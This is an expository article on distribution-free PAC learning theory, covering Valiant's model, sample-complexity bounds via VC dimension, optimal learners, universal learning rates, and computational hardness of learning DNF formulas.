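# Distribution-free PAC learning: what the model requires and how its variants relax it

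## What must a learner do to count as a PAC learner under any distribution?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning a yes/no rule from examples. A learner receives random inputs, each labeled by an unknown rule, and must output a rule that labels most future inputs correctly. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) introduced the model, which gave rise to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learning task needs. In its basic form the model is distribution-free, meaning that the learner must succeed within the same bounds on data and time whatever probability distribution the inputs come from.

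### Inputs, concepts and error

The inputs form a set X, usually the strings of n bits or the points of n-dimensional space. Each bit can stand for an attribute of an object, such as whether an animal has claws or whether it can fly.

A concept is a function that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every input. A concept class C is a set of concepts, usually all those that some simple kind of formula can express. One member of C, the target concept f, labels the examples. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives a pair (x, f(x)), where x is drawn independently from an unknown distribution D.

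The examples are independent of one another, but the bits of a single input need not be, as Zhang and Wang (2020) point out in *CS 228*, their notes from Valiant's course at Harvard. For example, "lives in the wild" and "lives in a circus" may each be true of many lions but never both true of the same one.

The learner uses its sample to compute a hypothesis h, which is also a yes/no function on X. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is a new draw from D.

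### The definition

An algorithm A is a PAC learner for C if there are two functions, m(n, ε, δ) and t(n, ε, δ), for which the following holds.

> Let f be any target concept in C, D any distribution on X, and ε and δ any numbers between 0 and 1. Given ε, δ and access to random examples labelled by f, A draws at most m(n, ε, δ) examples, runs for at most t(n, ε, δ) steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ outputs a hypothesis whose error is at most ε.

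The algorithm's quantifier comes before those for the target f and the distribution D, so a single algorithm must work for every target and every distribution. An algorithm that could depend on f could print f without looking at any data, and one that could depend on D would be solving the easier, distribution-specific problem. The bounds m and t also come before f and D, so someone who knows neither f nor D can still say in advance how many examples will be enough.

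The definition requires the learner to be only "approximately" correct because a sample can miss rare inputs. Suppose one input has probability 1/1000 under D. A learner that draws 100 examples will miss that input about 90 percent of the time, and may then have no way to tell its label. Since a sample of any size can miss sufficiently rare inputs, the definition allows mistakes on a set of inputs with total probability up to ε. The learner has to succeed only "probably" because the sample may be unrepresentative. All 100 draws could return the same input, for example, though this is unlikely, and no algorithm can learn much from such a sample. The parameter δ bounds the probability of drawing a sample this unrepresentative.

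In *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, Kearns illustrates both with a learner trying to tell lions from other animals. If very small lions exist but none appear in the sample, the learner will wrongly conclude that all lions are large. This does little harm, because small lions will be as rare in future as they were in training. But the sample might also happen to consist of circus lions that walk on two legs. If the learner concludes that lions walk on two legs, it will misclassify most of the lions it sees later.

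The definition measures error under the same distribution D that supplied the examples. If D could change after training, requiring success under every D would be hopeless, because an opponent could show the learner one input repeatedly and then test it on all the others. Kearns's example is the concept of a life-threatening situation. A child in the jungle learns about tigers, a child in the city learns about trucks, and neither has to recognise the other's danger. If the jungle child moves to the city, the model requires only that the same learning procedure work again on examples from the city.

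The learner knows C, n, ε and δ, but not f or D. Its only prior knowledge about f is the promise that f belongs to C, and some promise of this kind is unavoidable. Servedio (2025) observes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that if a fair coin decided every label, past labels would reveal nothing about future ones.

Efficient learning requires m and t to grow at most polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and in the size of the target formula if the class has a size parameter. The hypothesis h must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise an algorithm could output h quickly by postponing the computation until h is used. A learner is called proper if its hypotheses always belong to C, which the definition does not require.

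### Six classes of concepts

Most of the theory concerns a few classes. In the table, a literal is a variable or its negation, ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. The last column gives the value of each example function on the input 1100, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ and x₄ are 0.

| Class | Form of the rule | Example | On 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | An AND of literals | x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ | yes |
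| DNF formula | An OR of terms, each an AND of literals; its size is the number of terms | (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₄) | yes |
| Decision tree | A branching series of questions about single variables, with an answer at each leaf; its size is the number of leaves | If x₁ = 1, answer x₂; otherwise answer x₃ | yes |
| Halfspace | Yes when a weighted sum of the variables reaches a threshold | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3 | no |
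| Parity | Yes when an odd number of certain bits are 1 | x₁ + x₂ is odd | no |
| k-junta | Any rule that depends on at most k of the n variables | x₂ = x₄ (here k = 2) | no |

These classes overlap. A conjunction is a DNF formula with one term, and it is also a halfspace. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ is equivalent to x₁ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 2. A decision tree with s leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most s terms, one for each path that ends in yes, so the tree in the table becomes (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). A k-junta needs at most 2^k terms. A parity of k bits needs a large DNF formula, with 2^(k−1) terms, because flipping any one of those bits flips the answer, so every term has to fix all k of them.

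DNF formulas have been the field's standard test case from the beginning. Valiant thought they were especially easy for people to understand and expected that any practical learning system would have to allow for them.

### The elimination algorithm for conjunctions

Conjunctions are the simplest class in the table that an efficient algorithm can learn under every distribution. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ ∧ ¬xₙ, which is false on every input. It then deletes every literal that is false in any positive example. The conjunction of the remaining literals is the hypothesis.

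When n = 4 and the target is x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, a first positive example of 1100 makes ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ and x₄ false. The learner deletes them, which leaves x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄. If 1001 comes next, the learner also deletes x₂ and ¬x₄, and the hypothesis equals the target.

The algorithm never deletes a literal that belongs to the target, because such a literal is true in every positive example. The hypothesis h therefore contains all the target's literals and perhaps some extra ones, so it can err only by labeling a positive example negative. It labels the positive examples in the sample correctly because the algorithm has deleted every literal that is false in any of them, so h is consistent with the whole sample. The running time is roughly the number of examples times n.

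A learner can easily check that its hypothesis is correct on the sample, but the definition requires low error on new draws from D. A counting argument connects the two. Servedio credits it to 1987 work by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

### How many examples are enough for a finite class

Let H be any finite set of hypotheses, and let the learner output any member of H that is consistent with its sample. The claim is that

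m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples suffice. It holds for every consistent learner, whatever method it uses to find its hypothesis.

For the proof, fix a target f and a distribution D, and call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with f on a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the m examples are independent, it agrees with all of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, and this is at most e^(−εm).

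That settles the matter for one hypothesis chosen in advance. The learner, however, chooses after it has seen the sample, and with many bad hypotheses around, one of them might fit by luck. Here the proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most

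|H| · e^(−εm).

With m as above, this equals δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every bad hypothesis disagrees with at least one example, and any hypothesis consistent with all the examples has error at most ε.

For conjunctions, |H| is 3ⁿ, since each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all. (The contradictory starting hypothesis adds one more, which has a negligible effect.) With n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 22 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so about 250 examples are enough, even though there are more than a million possible inputs.

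The required number of examples is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the count only to about 358, while halving ε doubles it. An older analysis of the same algorithm, which Kearns and Zhang and Wang both give, treats the literals one at a time and allows each an error of ε/2n. Its bound is (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln(1/δ)), or about 2,700 positive examples for the original values of n, ε and δ. This is more than ten times the first bound because the proof is cruder.

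The proof assumes nothing about the shape of D. Which hypotheses are bad depends on D, but there are never more than |H| of them, and each has, by definition, a probability greater than ε of disagreeing with the next example. The proof does require the examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution that defines the error. If the training and test distributions differed, a hypothesis could be bad on the test inputs and still agree with every training example.

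The bound depends on |H| through its logarithm, which is the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis. In an example from Zhang and Wang, a rule labels each number from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ positive or negative, and the learner sees the labels of 300 random numbers. Without any assumption about the rule, these labels don't determine any of the others. But if some 100-bit program computes the rule, then every 100-bit program that fits all 300 examples has error at most 25 percent, except with probability below one in a million.

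The same bound applies to DNF formulas. There are at most 3^(ns) of them with s terms, so for ten terms over 20 variables, about 2,230 examples are enough at the same ε and δ. The difficulty is evidently computation rather than data. The elimination step works because a positive example of a conjunction satisfies every literal in it, but a positive example of a DNF formula satisfies at least one term without revealing which, so DNF has no counterpart to that step. A learner could try all the formulas until one fitted, but that search takes exponential time. The bound gives nothing when H is infinite, as it is for halfspaces over the real numbers. In that case, a quantity called the VC dimension takes the place of ln|H|.

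### The 1984 paper and its predecessors

Valiant's definition differs from the modern one above in several ways. His learner could call a routine named EXAMPLES, which returned random positive examples only. It could also use a second routine, ORACLE, to check whether an input of its choosing was a positive example, which is now called a membership query. The hypothesis had to belong to the class being learned and could never label a negative example positive, although it could miss a small fraction of the positive examples. A single parameter h replaced ε and δ, with 1/h bounding both the error and the probability of failure.

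Inputs could also be incomplete. Each variable was 0, 1 or * (undetermined), and a concept was true of an incomplete input only if it was true of every way of filling in the gaps. Valiant wanted the resources needed for learning to depend on the variables determined in natural examples, not on the possibly enormous number of variables in the learner's vocabulary.

The paper also considered more powerful oracles. One reports whether at least one way of filling in an incomplete input makes the rule true, and others answer questions about which variables occur together in the rule's minimal terms. With a few such oracles and no random examples, a learner can exactly recover any formula in which each variable appears only once. Valiant did not argue that these oracles were realistic. Most later work has used only complete inputs, and according to Servedio, a richer theory has developed for them.

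Some of these differences are only details of presentation. For example, Kearns uses one distribution for positive examples and another for negative ones, but Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, showed that the same classes are learnable in polynomial time in this version and in the version with a single D. The ban on false positives is a substantive difference. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, counted examples and queries but not running time, and proved that every class learnable in the 1984 model is PAC learnable, but some PAC learnable classes are not learnable in the 1984 model.

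Their counterexample is a very simple class, containing the concept that labels every n-bit input positive and every concept that labels exactly one input negative. A PAC learner can classify everything as positive unless it sees a negative example, which identifies the exception. If it sees none, the exception is probably too rare to matter. In the 1984 model, all random examples are positive, and polynomially many queries cover only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs. When D is uniform over the positive inputs, the hypothesis has to classify most of the unexamined inputs as positive. One of those may be the exception, and a single false positive counts as failure.

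In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning called identification in the limit. The learner receives an endless stream of data about an unknown formal language and revises its guess as it goes. It succeeds if from some point on its guess is exactly right and never changes. The model has no probability distribution and no time limit. Valiant's 1984 requirement is weaker in that the answer may be approximate, but much stronger in that the learner must find it within a polynomial number of steps.

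Vladimir Vapnik's statistical theory is closer to the PAC model. He and Alexey Chervonenkis had already proved bounds on sample size that hold for every distribution, and PAC theorists later adopted them. But Kearns notes that researchers in this kind of pattern recognition treated computing time as a secondary concern, whereas Valiant made efficient computation part of his definition of learning.

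Three main variants each change a different part of the modern definition. Distribution-specific learning fixes D in advance, for example as the uniform distribution on bit strings, so the algorithm can exploit what it knows about the inputs. Learning with membership queries keeps D arbitrary but lets the learner request the label of any input it chooses. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some concept in C fits the labels, and requires the learner only to come within ε of the lowest error that any concept in C achieves.

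## How many examples are needed when the distribution is unknown?

The counting bound fails for infinite classes, but the rules in such a class can label a finite sample in only finitely many ways. For example, one infinite class contains the rules that label a real number positive if it is at or above some threshold. These rules produce only eleven different labelings of ten distinct points, because each labeling depends only on how many points lie below the threshold. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the size of a class by the labelings it can produce on finite sets of inputs.

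### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class C shatters a set of k inputs if the functions in C produce all 2^k possible labelings of them. The VC dimension d of C is the size of the largest set that C shatters. If C shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite. Proving that d = k requires finding one set of k inputs that C shatters and showing that C shatters no set of k + 1.

Let C be the class of intervals on the real line, where points inside an interval are labeled positive and points outside it negative. An interval can contain both of two given points, either one alone, or neither, so C shatters every pair. No interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so C shatters no set of three points and its VC dimension is 2. By the same reasoning, the class of unions of up to s intervals has VC dimension 2s.

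Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. For the lower half of this claim, take the origin and the n points that have a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Write the desired labels as y₀ for the origin and y₁, …, yₙ for the others, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The halfspace that answers yes when

y₀/2 + y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ ≥ 0

gives every one of these points its desired label.

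Halfspaces cannot shatter any set of n + 2 points p₁, …, pₙ₊₂. Some numbers aᵢ, not all zero, satisfy Σaᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢpᵢ = 0, because these are n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. Suppose a halfspace w·x ≥ t contained the points with positive aᵢ and excluded those with negative aᵢ. Then no term of the sum Σaᵢ(w·pᵢ − t) would be negative, and at least one would be positive. But the sum equals w·Σaᵢpᵢ − tΣaᵢ, which is zero, so no halfspace can separate the points this way.

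A finite class C has VC dimension at most log₂|C|, since it takes 2^d concepts to shatter d inputs. The VC dimension can be much smaller. For example, there are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) halfspaces on n-bit strings, so log₂|C| grows like n², but the VC dimension is at most n + 1.

For DNF formulas with s terms over n variables, the VC dimension lies between s and about 1.6ns. With ten terms and 20 variables, that is between 10 and 317. The upper limit comes from counting the formulas. The lower limit holds because a formula can match any labeling of s inputs by giving each positive input its own term, which fixes all n bits.

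Convex polygons in the plane have infinite VC dimension. Take any number of points on a circle and choose any subset of them. The polygon with its corners at the chosen points contains those points and none of the others.

### Finite VC dimension and learnability

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class is learnable under every distribution, with one bound on the number of examples, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem leaves running time aside. When d is finite, a learner can output any concept in C that is consistent with

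m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. When d is infinite, no number of examples is enough. Convex polygons are therefore not learnable in this sense, though they become learnable if the number of examples may grow with the number of sides of the target.

The theorem excludes trivial classes and assumes that certain sets have well-defined probabilities. It can fail without that assumption. For example, if the continuum hypothesis holds, there is a class of VC dimension 1 with a consistent learner whose error is always 1. No class that would be used in practice behaves like this.

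The proof of the upper bound begins with the growth function Π(m), the largest number of labelings that C produces on any m inputs. It equals 2^m as long as m ≤ d. Beyond d it grows only polynomially:

Π(m) ≤ (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d) ≤ (em/d)^d.

Intervals, for example, produce 56 of the 1,024 conceivable labelings of ten points.

The first inequality follows by induction on m. For any input x in the set, the other m − 1 inputs have at most as many labelings as the formula gives for m − 1 and d. Including x adds one labeling for each labeling of the others that allows x to receive either label. Those labelings of the others form a family of VC dimension at most d − 1, because if the family shatters a set, C shatters that set together with x. The formula's sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the recursion of Pascal's triangle, so adding the bounds on the two counts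 gives the formula for m and d.

Two hypotheses can agree on the whole sample and have very different errors under D, so counting labelings does not count the bad hypotheses. The union bound from the finite case therefore cannot be applied directly to the Π(m) labelings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by imagining a second sample of m examples, which the learner never sees. The argument has three steps.

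1. Suppose some hypothesis fits the real sample perfectly but has error greater than ε. If m is at least 2/ε, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the imaginary sample with probability above one half. So the probability that such a hypothesis exists is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the real sample and at least εm/2 on the imaginary one.
2. This last event depends only on the labels of 2m inputs, and there are at most Π(2m) ways for a hypothesis to be right or wrong on them.
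3. All 2m inputs come independently from D, so every way of dividing them between the two samples is equally likely. If a hypothesis makes k mistakes in total, the chance that all of them land in the imaginary sample is at most 2^(−k).

The union bound over the Π(2m) patterns then shows that a consistent hypothesis with error above ε exists with probability at most

2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

As m grows, the exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial factor grows, and solving for m gives a bound of the form stated above. The argument uses only one property of D, the symmetry between the two samples, which holds for every distribution. The factor log(1/ε) comes from the growth function, because m is roughly d/ε and the logarithm of (2em/d)^d is therefore about d·log(1/ε).

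### Why d/ε examples are necessary

For the lower bound, an opponent who knows the class and ε chooses a distribution on which every learner does badly. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution on d inputs that C shatters. One input has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d − 1, the rare inputs, share the remaining 4ε equally. Nearly every example is then a copy of the common input and gives no information about the rare ones.

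We label each rare input with a fair coin flip. C shatters the set, so some concept in C matches the resulting labels. Suppose the learner draws fewer than (d − 1)/(16ε) examples.

1. On average, fewer than a quarter as many draws land on rare inputs as there are rare inputs. So with probability above one half, the learner misses more than half of the rare inputs, which together have probability greater than 2ε.
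2. The labels it has seen carry no information about the missing ones, so each of its answers there is right with probability one half. With probability at least one half, it gets at least half of them wrong.
3. When both of these things happen, its error is greater than ε.

The learner therefore fails with probability above 1/4, averaged over the coin flips, so it fails that often on at least one fixed target. Any learner with δ ≤ 1/4 needs at least (d − 1)/(16ε) examples, regardless of its method or running time. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant published a bound of this kind in 1989, with 32 in place of 16. If d is infinite, the opponent can start from an arbitrarily large shattered set, so no sample size is sufficient.

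Two concepts that agree on an input a and differ on an input b are enough to show the dependence on δ. Let b have probability just over ε and a have the rest. All m draws return a with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and the learner then has to guess the label of b. Keeping that probability below δ takes roughly (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples.

The proof depends on the opponent's freedom to choose D after learning ε. As ε shrinks, the opponent makes the rare inputs rarer, which produces the factor 1/ε. Blumer and colleagues had proved a weaker bound using the uniform distribution on a shattered set. That distribution is the same for every ε, and the bound never exceeds d. The argument also does not apply when D is fixed in advance as, for example, the uniform distribution on an interval, because that distribution gives every finite set probability zero. The number of examples needed under a known distribution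 depends on a different quantity.

### Removing the logarithm

After 1989 the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples differed by a factor of log(1/ε). This gap cannot be closed entirely, because a learner that has to output a member of C may need the extra examples.

Let C consist of the 100 concepts that each label exactly one of 100 inputs positive, so that d = 1. Let D be uniform over the 99 inputs that the target concept labels negative. A proper learner must label one input positive, though it never sees a positive example. If it picks the wrong one, its error is 1/99, slightly more than ε = 0.01. It can rule out an input only by seeing it, so it needs about 680 draws to choose correctly with probability 95 percent. An improper learner can label every input negative until a positive example appears, and 300 examples are then enough under every distribution. With more inputs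 and a smaller ε, the ratio of the two sample sizes grows like log(1/ε). Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that the upper bound with the logarithm is the best possible for proper learners in general.

Improper learners can avoid the logarithm by taking a majority vote. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that for every class of VC dimension d the optimal number of examples is of the order

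(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

The proof builds on an idea of Hans Simon's about how often two classifiers err together. Suppose a classifier h is wrong on a region of probability p, and another classifier g is consistent with m examples that are independent of h. About pm of those examples fall in the region where h is wrong, and g is right on all of them. Within that region, g therefore has an error of about (d/pm)·log(pm/d). Multiplying by p gives the probability that both are wrong on a new input:

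(d/m) · log(pm/d).

For an ordinary consistent classifier h, p is about (d/m)·log(m/d), which reduces the logarithm in the formula to a logarithm of a logarithm. The logarithm would be a constant if p were only a constant times d/m.

Hanneke's algorithm reaches that point by recursion. It divides the sample into quarters, S₀ to S₃, and calls itself three times on S₀. Each call also receives two of the other quarters as additional training data and omits the third. By induction, the majority vote within each call is wrong with probability at most a constant times d/m. The classifiers from the other two calls were all trained on the quarter that this call omitted, so they are rarely wrong in the same places. Whenever the overall vote is wrong, the vote within at least one call is wrong too, along with at least a quarter of the classifiers from the other two calls. The overall error is therefore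 at most twelve times the probability that the vote within a randomly chosen call and a randomly chosen classifier from the other two calls are both wrong.

Hanneke's method produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 voters from a sample of 4¹⁰ examples, about a million. Larsen (2022) showed in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, an older method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, also achieves the optimal order. In bagging, each voter trains on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original sample. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2m/δ) voters, which is 316 for the same million examples and δ = 0.05. Hanneke's induction does not carry over to bagging, because a moderate number of random subsamples together cover almost all of the data and leave too little for an independent test. Larsen instead compared the vote with an average over all possible subsamples.

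*Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) reduces the computation needed for training. The number of examples its algorithm needs is also of the optimal order, but the algorithm never trains a consistent classifier on more than 550d examples at a time, however large the full sample is.

A learner can achieve the optimal error rate by splitting its sample into thirds, finding a concept consistent with each third, and predicting by majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that the average error of this rule has the optimal order d/m, which a single consistent classifier cannot guarantee. Their high-probability bound had an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured a better analysis would remove. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

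In *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) used information theory to obtain the optimal average error. They took 2m examples, trained a learner on a random half, and measured how much its pattern of mistakes reveals about which half was used for training. The known bound for a single consistent classifier is about d·log m bits, but they proved a bound proportional to d for a randomized majority vote of five classifiers.

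### What the bounds give in numbers

Halfspaces in 100 dimensions have d = 101. The table shows the number of examples each general theorem gives for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fewer than this fail, for any learner | 625 |
| Enough for any consistent halfspace | 282,000 |
| Enough for the recursive vote of Hanneke | 19 million |
| Enough for majority-of-three, from Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | 104 billion |

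The figure of 282,000 comes from solving the doubled-sample inequality directly. The simpler formula in the 1989 theorem gives 836,000.

The learners with the optimal order have by far the worst guarantees here because their proven bounds include large constant factors of 1,800 for Hanneke's algorithm and 10⁷ for majority-of-three. For this class and δ, Hanneke's bound is smaller than the 1989 formula only when ε is below about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most of the excess in these bounds comes from loose proofs. Majority-of-three is wrong only where at least two of its voters are wrong, so applying the doubled-sample bound to each voter separately shows that about 1.3 million examples are enough for this learner.

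Nobody knows the smallest constant c for which c(d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for every class. Hanneke expected that reducing the constant 1,800 by much more than a factor of ten would take a different analysis, and perhaps a different algorithm. He suggested the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, whose average error is close to optimal even in its constant. But in 2023 Ishaq Aden-Ali and three co-authors showed that this algorithm's error is not always of the optimal order when the guarantee must hold with high probability.

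### Learning curves for a single distribution

The lower bound of (d − 1)/(16ε) uses a different distribution for each ε, but someone who trains a classifier on more and more data draws from only one. If D stays fixed at any of the opponent's distributions, the learner eventually sees every rare input, and its average error then falls exponentially. A learning curve plots error against sample size for one distribution, whereas the PAC bound traces the highest error on any such curve at each sample size. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that distribution-free bounds are therefore too pessimistic to explain practice, and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the theory predicted.

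Their alternative changes the order of the quantifiers. A class is universally learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every target and every distribution D, there are constants C and c for which

average error after m examples ≤ C · R(cm) for all m.

The learner still has to work for every D, but C and c may now depend on D. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, the best possible rate for a class is either exponential (e^(−m)), linear (1/m) or arbitrarily slow. No class has a best rate of, say, 1/m² or 1/√m. In the arbitrarily slow case, the error still tends to zero for every D, but for any rate, however slow, some D makes the learner slower.

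| Class | VC dimension | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | linear |
| Inputs in separate blocks of size 1, 2, 3, …; each concept is a subset of one block | infinite | exponential |
| All measurable functions on the real line | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

With a threshold on the whole numbers, the learner needs no more examples once it has seen the nearest inputs that D can produce on either side of the threshold. The chance of missing one of them falls exponentially with the number of examples, m. On the real line there may be no nearest input, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, as does the gap between the closest negative and positive examples. In the class made of blocks, one positive example identifies the block and leaves only finitely many concepts. This class is still not PAC learnable,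 because for any number of examples an opponent can choose a larger block.

The boundary between exponential and linear rates depends on whether the concept class C has an infinite Littlestone tree. Classes without one have exponential rates. Each node of the tree is an input with one branch for yes and one for no, and every finite path from the root must be consistent with some concept in C. Thresholds on the real line have such a tree because there is another input to ask about between any two candidate thresholds. Thresholds on the whole numbers do not, because a single yes answer leaves only finitely many possible thresholds.

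The boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates depends on a similar tree, the VCL tree. Each node holds a set of inputs and has a branch for every labeling of that set, and the sets grow with depth. A class with an infinite VCL tree requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Consistency with the data guarantees less here than in the PAC model. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) describes classes whose optimal rate is 1/m but for which consistent learners guarantee only log(m)/m, or no rate at all. The optimal learners of Bousquet and colleagues instead use winning strategies for infinite games. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) extended the theory to labels that no concept fits, where four rates are possible instead of three.

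Universal rates do not replace the PAC bound for deciding how many examples to collect, because their constants depend on D, which the learner does not know. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the error falls exponentially for every D, but if the input next to the threshold has probability one in a million, the fall may not become noticeable until the learner has seen about a million examples. The PAC bound is also not always pessimistic for a single distribution. András Antos and Gábor Lugosi showed in 1998 that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d where, for any learner, some fixed D keeps the learner's average error above a constant times d/m for infinitely many m.

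Universal rates do not distinguish between classes of rules on n-bit strings, such as conjunctions, parities and DNF formulas. With n fixed, every such class is finite, and every finite class has an exponential rate or better. Any dependence on n or on the size of the formula appears only in the constants.

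## How is running time measured, and why is it a separate cost?

Sample-size bounds leave out the time a learner spends finding its hypothesis. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the target, and evaluating its hypothesis on any input takes no longer than the same bound.

Drawing an example takes at least one step, so a bound on time also bounds the number of examples. Allowing 1/δ in place of log(1/δ) would not change which classes qualify, because a learner can raise its confidence by repetition with little extra computation.

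Without the condition on the hypothesis, a learner could store its sample and output the instruction "to label x, go through the concepts in C until one fits the stored examples, then apply that concept to x." Writing this instruction takes almost no time, and the resulting labels are accurate by the counting bound. Blanc, Koch and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) that every class would then be efficiently learnable. Kearns gives the example of a learner that quickly outputs a system of differential equations that can only be solved by a lengthy approximation for each new input.

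### Few examples, many candidates

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each computing a simple function of input bits or earlier gates' outputs. Its size is the number of gates. Any polynomial-time program can be turned into circuits of polynomial size, so the class of polynomial-size circuits covers nearly every rule that a computer could apply quickly.

In a circuit with 20 input bits and 100 NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1, each gate's two inputs come from at most 119 possibilities. There are therefore fewer than 119²⁰⁰ such circuits, or about 10⁴¹⁵. By the counting bound, about 9,600 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. That is a modest amount of data, but a learner that tries circuits one at a time until it finds one consistent with the examples may have to test a large share of the 10⁴¹⁵.

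Nobody has proved that a much faster search is impossible. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit against the sample, so the search is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If P = NP, a computer could also find such solutions in polynomial time, and circuits and almost every other class in the theory would be efficiently learnable. Hardness results for learning therefore have to assume at least that P ≠ NP. Because learners may use randomness, the usual assumption is the slightly stronger RP ≠ NP, meaning that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

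The search is hard only because the circuit has to be small. A learner can fit any sample with a DNF formula that has one term for each positive example, but this formula memorizes the data and is false on every input outside the sample. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) studies formulas built from any fixed finite set of connectives. If one of these formulas fits the sample, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient PAC learning is possible only when the connectives express nothing beyond conjunctions, disjunctions or parities.

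A fit predicts well when it is much shorter than the data. Suppose an algorithm always finds a consistent hypothesis that takes at most p·m^β bits to write down, where m is the number of examples, p is polynomial in n and the size of the target, and β is less than 1. There are about 2^(p·m^β) such hypotheses, so the counting bound requires

m ≥ (1/ε)(p·m^β·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

The left side grows faster than the right, so for fixed δ the inequality holds once m is somewhat larger than (p/ε)^(1/(1−β)). Algorithms of this kind are called Occam algorithms. With β = 1, as in memorization, the inequality may never hold.

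### Colouring graphs with a DNF learner

The search is already hard for DNF formulas with only three terms. For 20 variables there are at most 3⁶⁰ such formulas, so 689 examples suffice at the same ε and δ. But Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner can always output a 3-term DNF formula as its hypothesis.

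Their proof shows that such a learner could solve graph colouring problems. For three terms, the problem is to give each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge have different colours. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

The proof turns a graph with n vertices into a set of labeled n-bit strings. Vertex i becomes a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere. An edge between i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere. The table shows the examples for a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, with vertex 4 attached to vertex 3.

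| Vertex | Positive example | Edge | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111 | 1–2 | 0011 |
| 2 | 1011 | 1–3 | 0101 |
| 3 | 1101 | 2–3 | 1001 |
| 4 | 1110 | 3–4 | 1100 |

Colour vertices 1 and 4 red, 2 blue and 3 green. For each colour, write the AND of all the variables whose vertices do not have that colour:

(x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄).

The positive example for a vertex satisfies the term for that vertex's colour, because the example's only 0 is in a position the term leaves out. A negative example could satisfy a term only if the term left out the positions of both its 0s, but then both ends of an edge would have the same colour. So the formula fits all eight examples, and the same construction works for any graph with a valid colouring.

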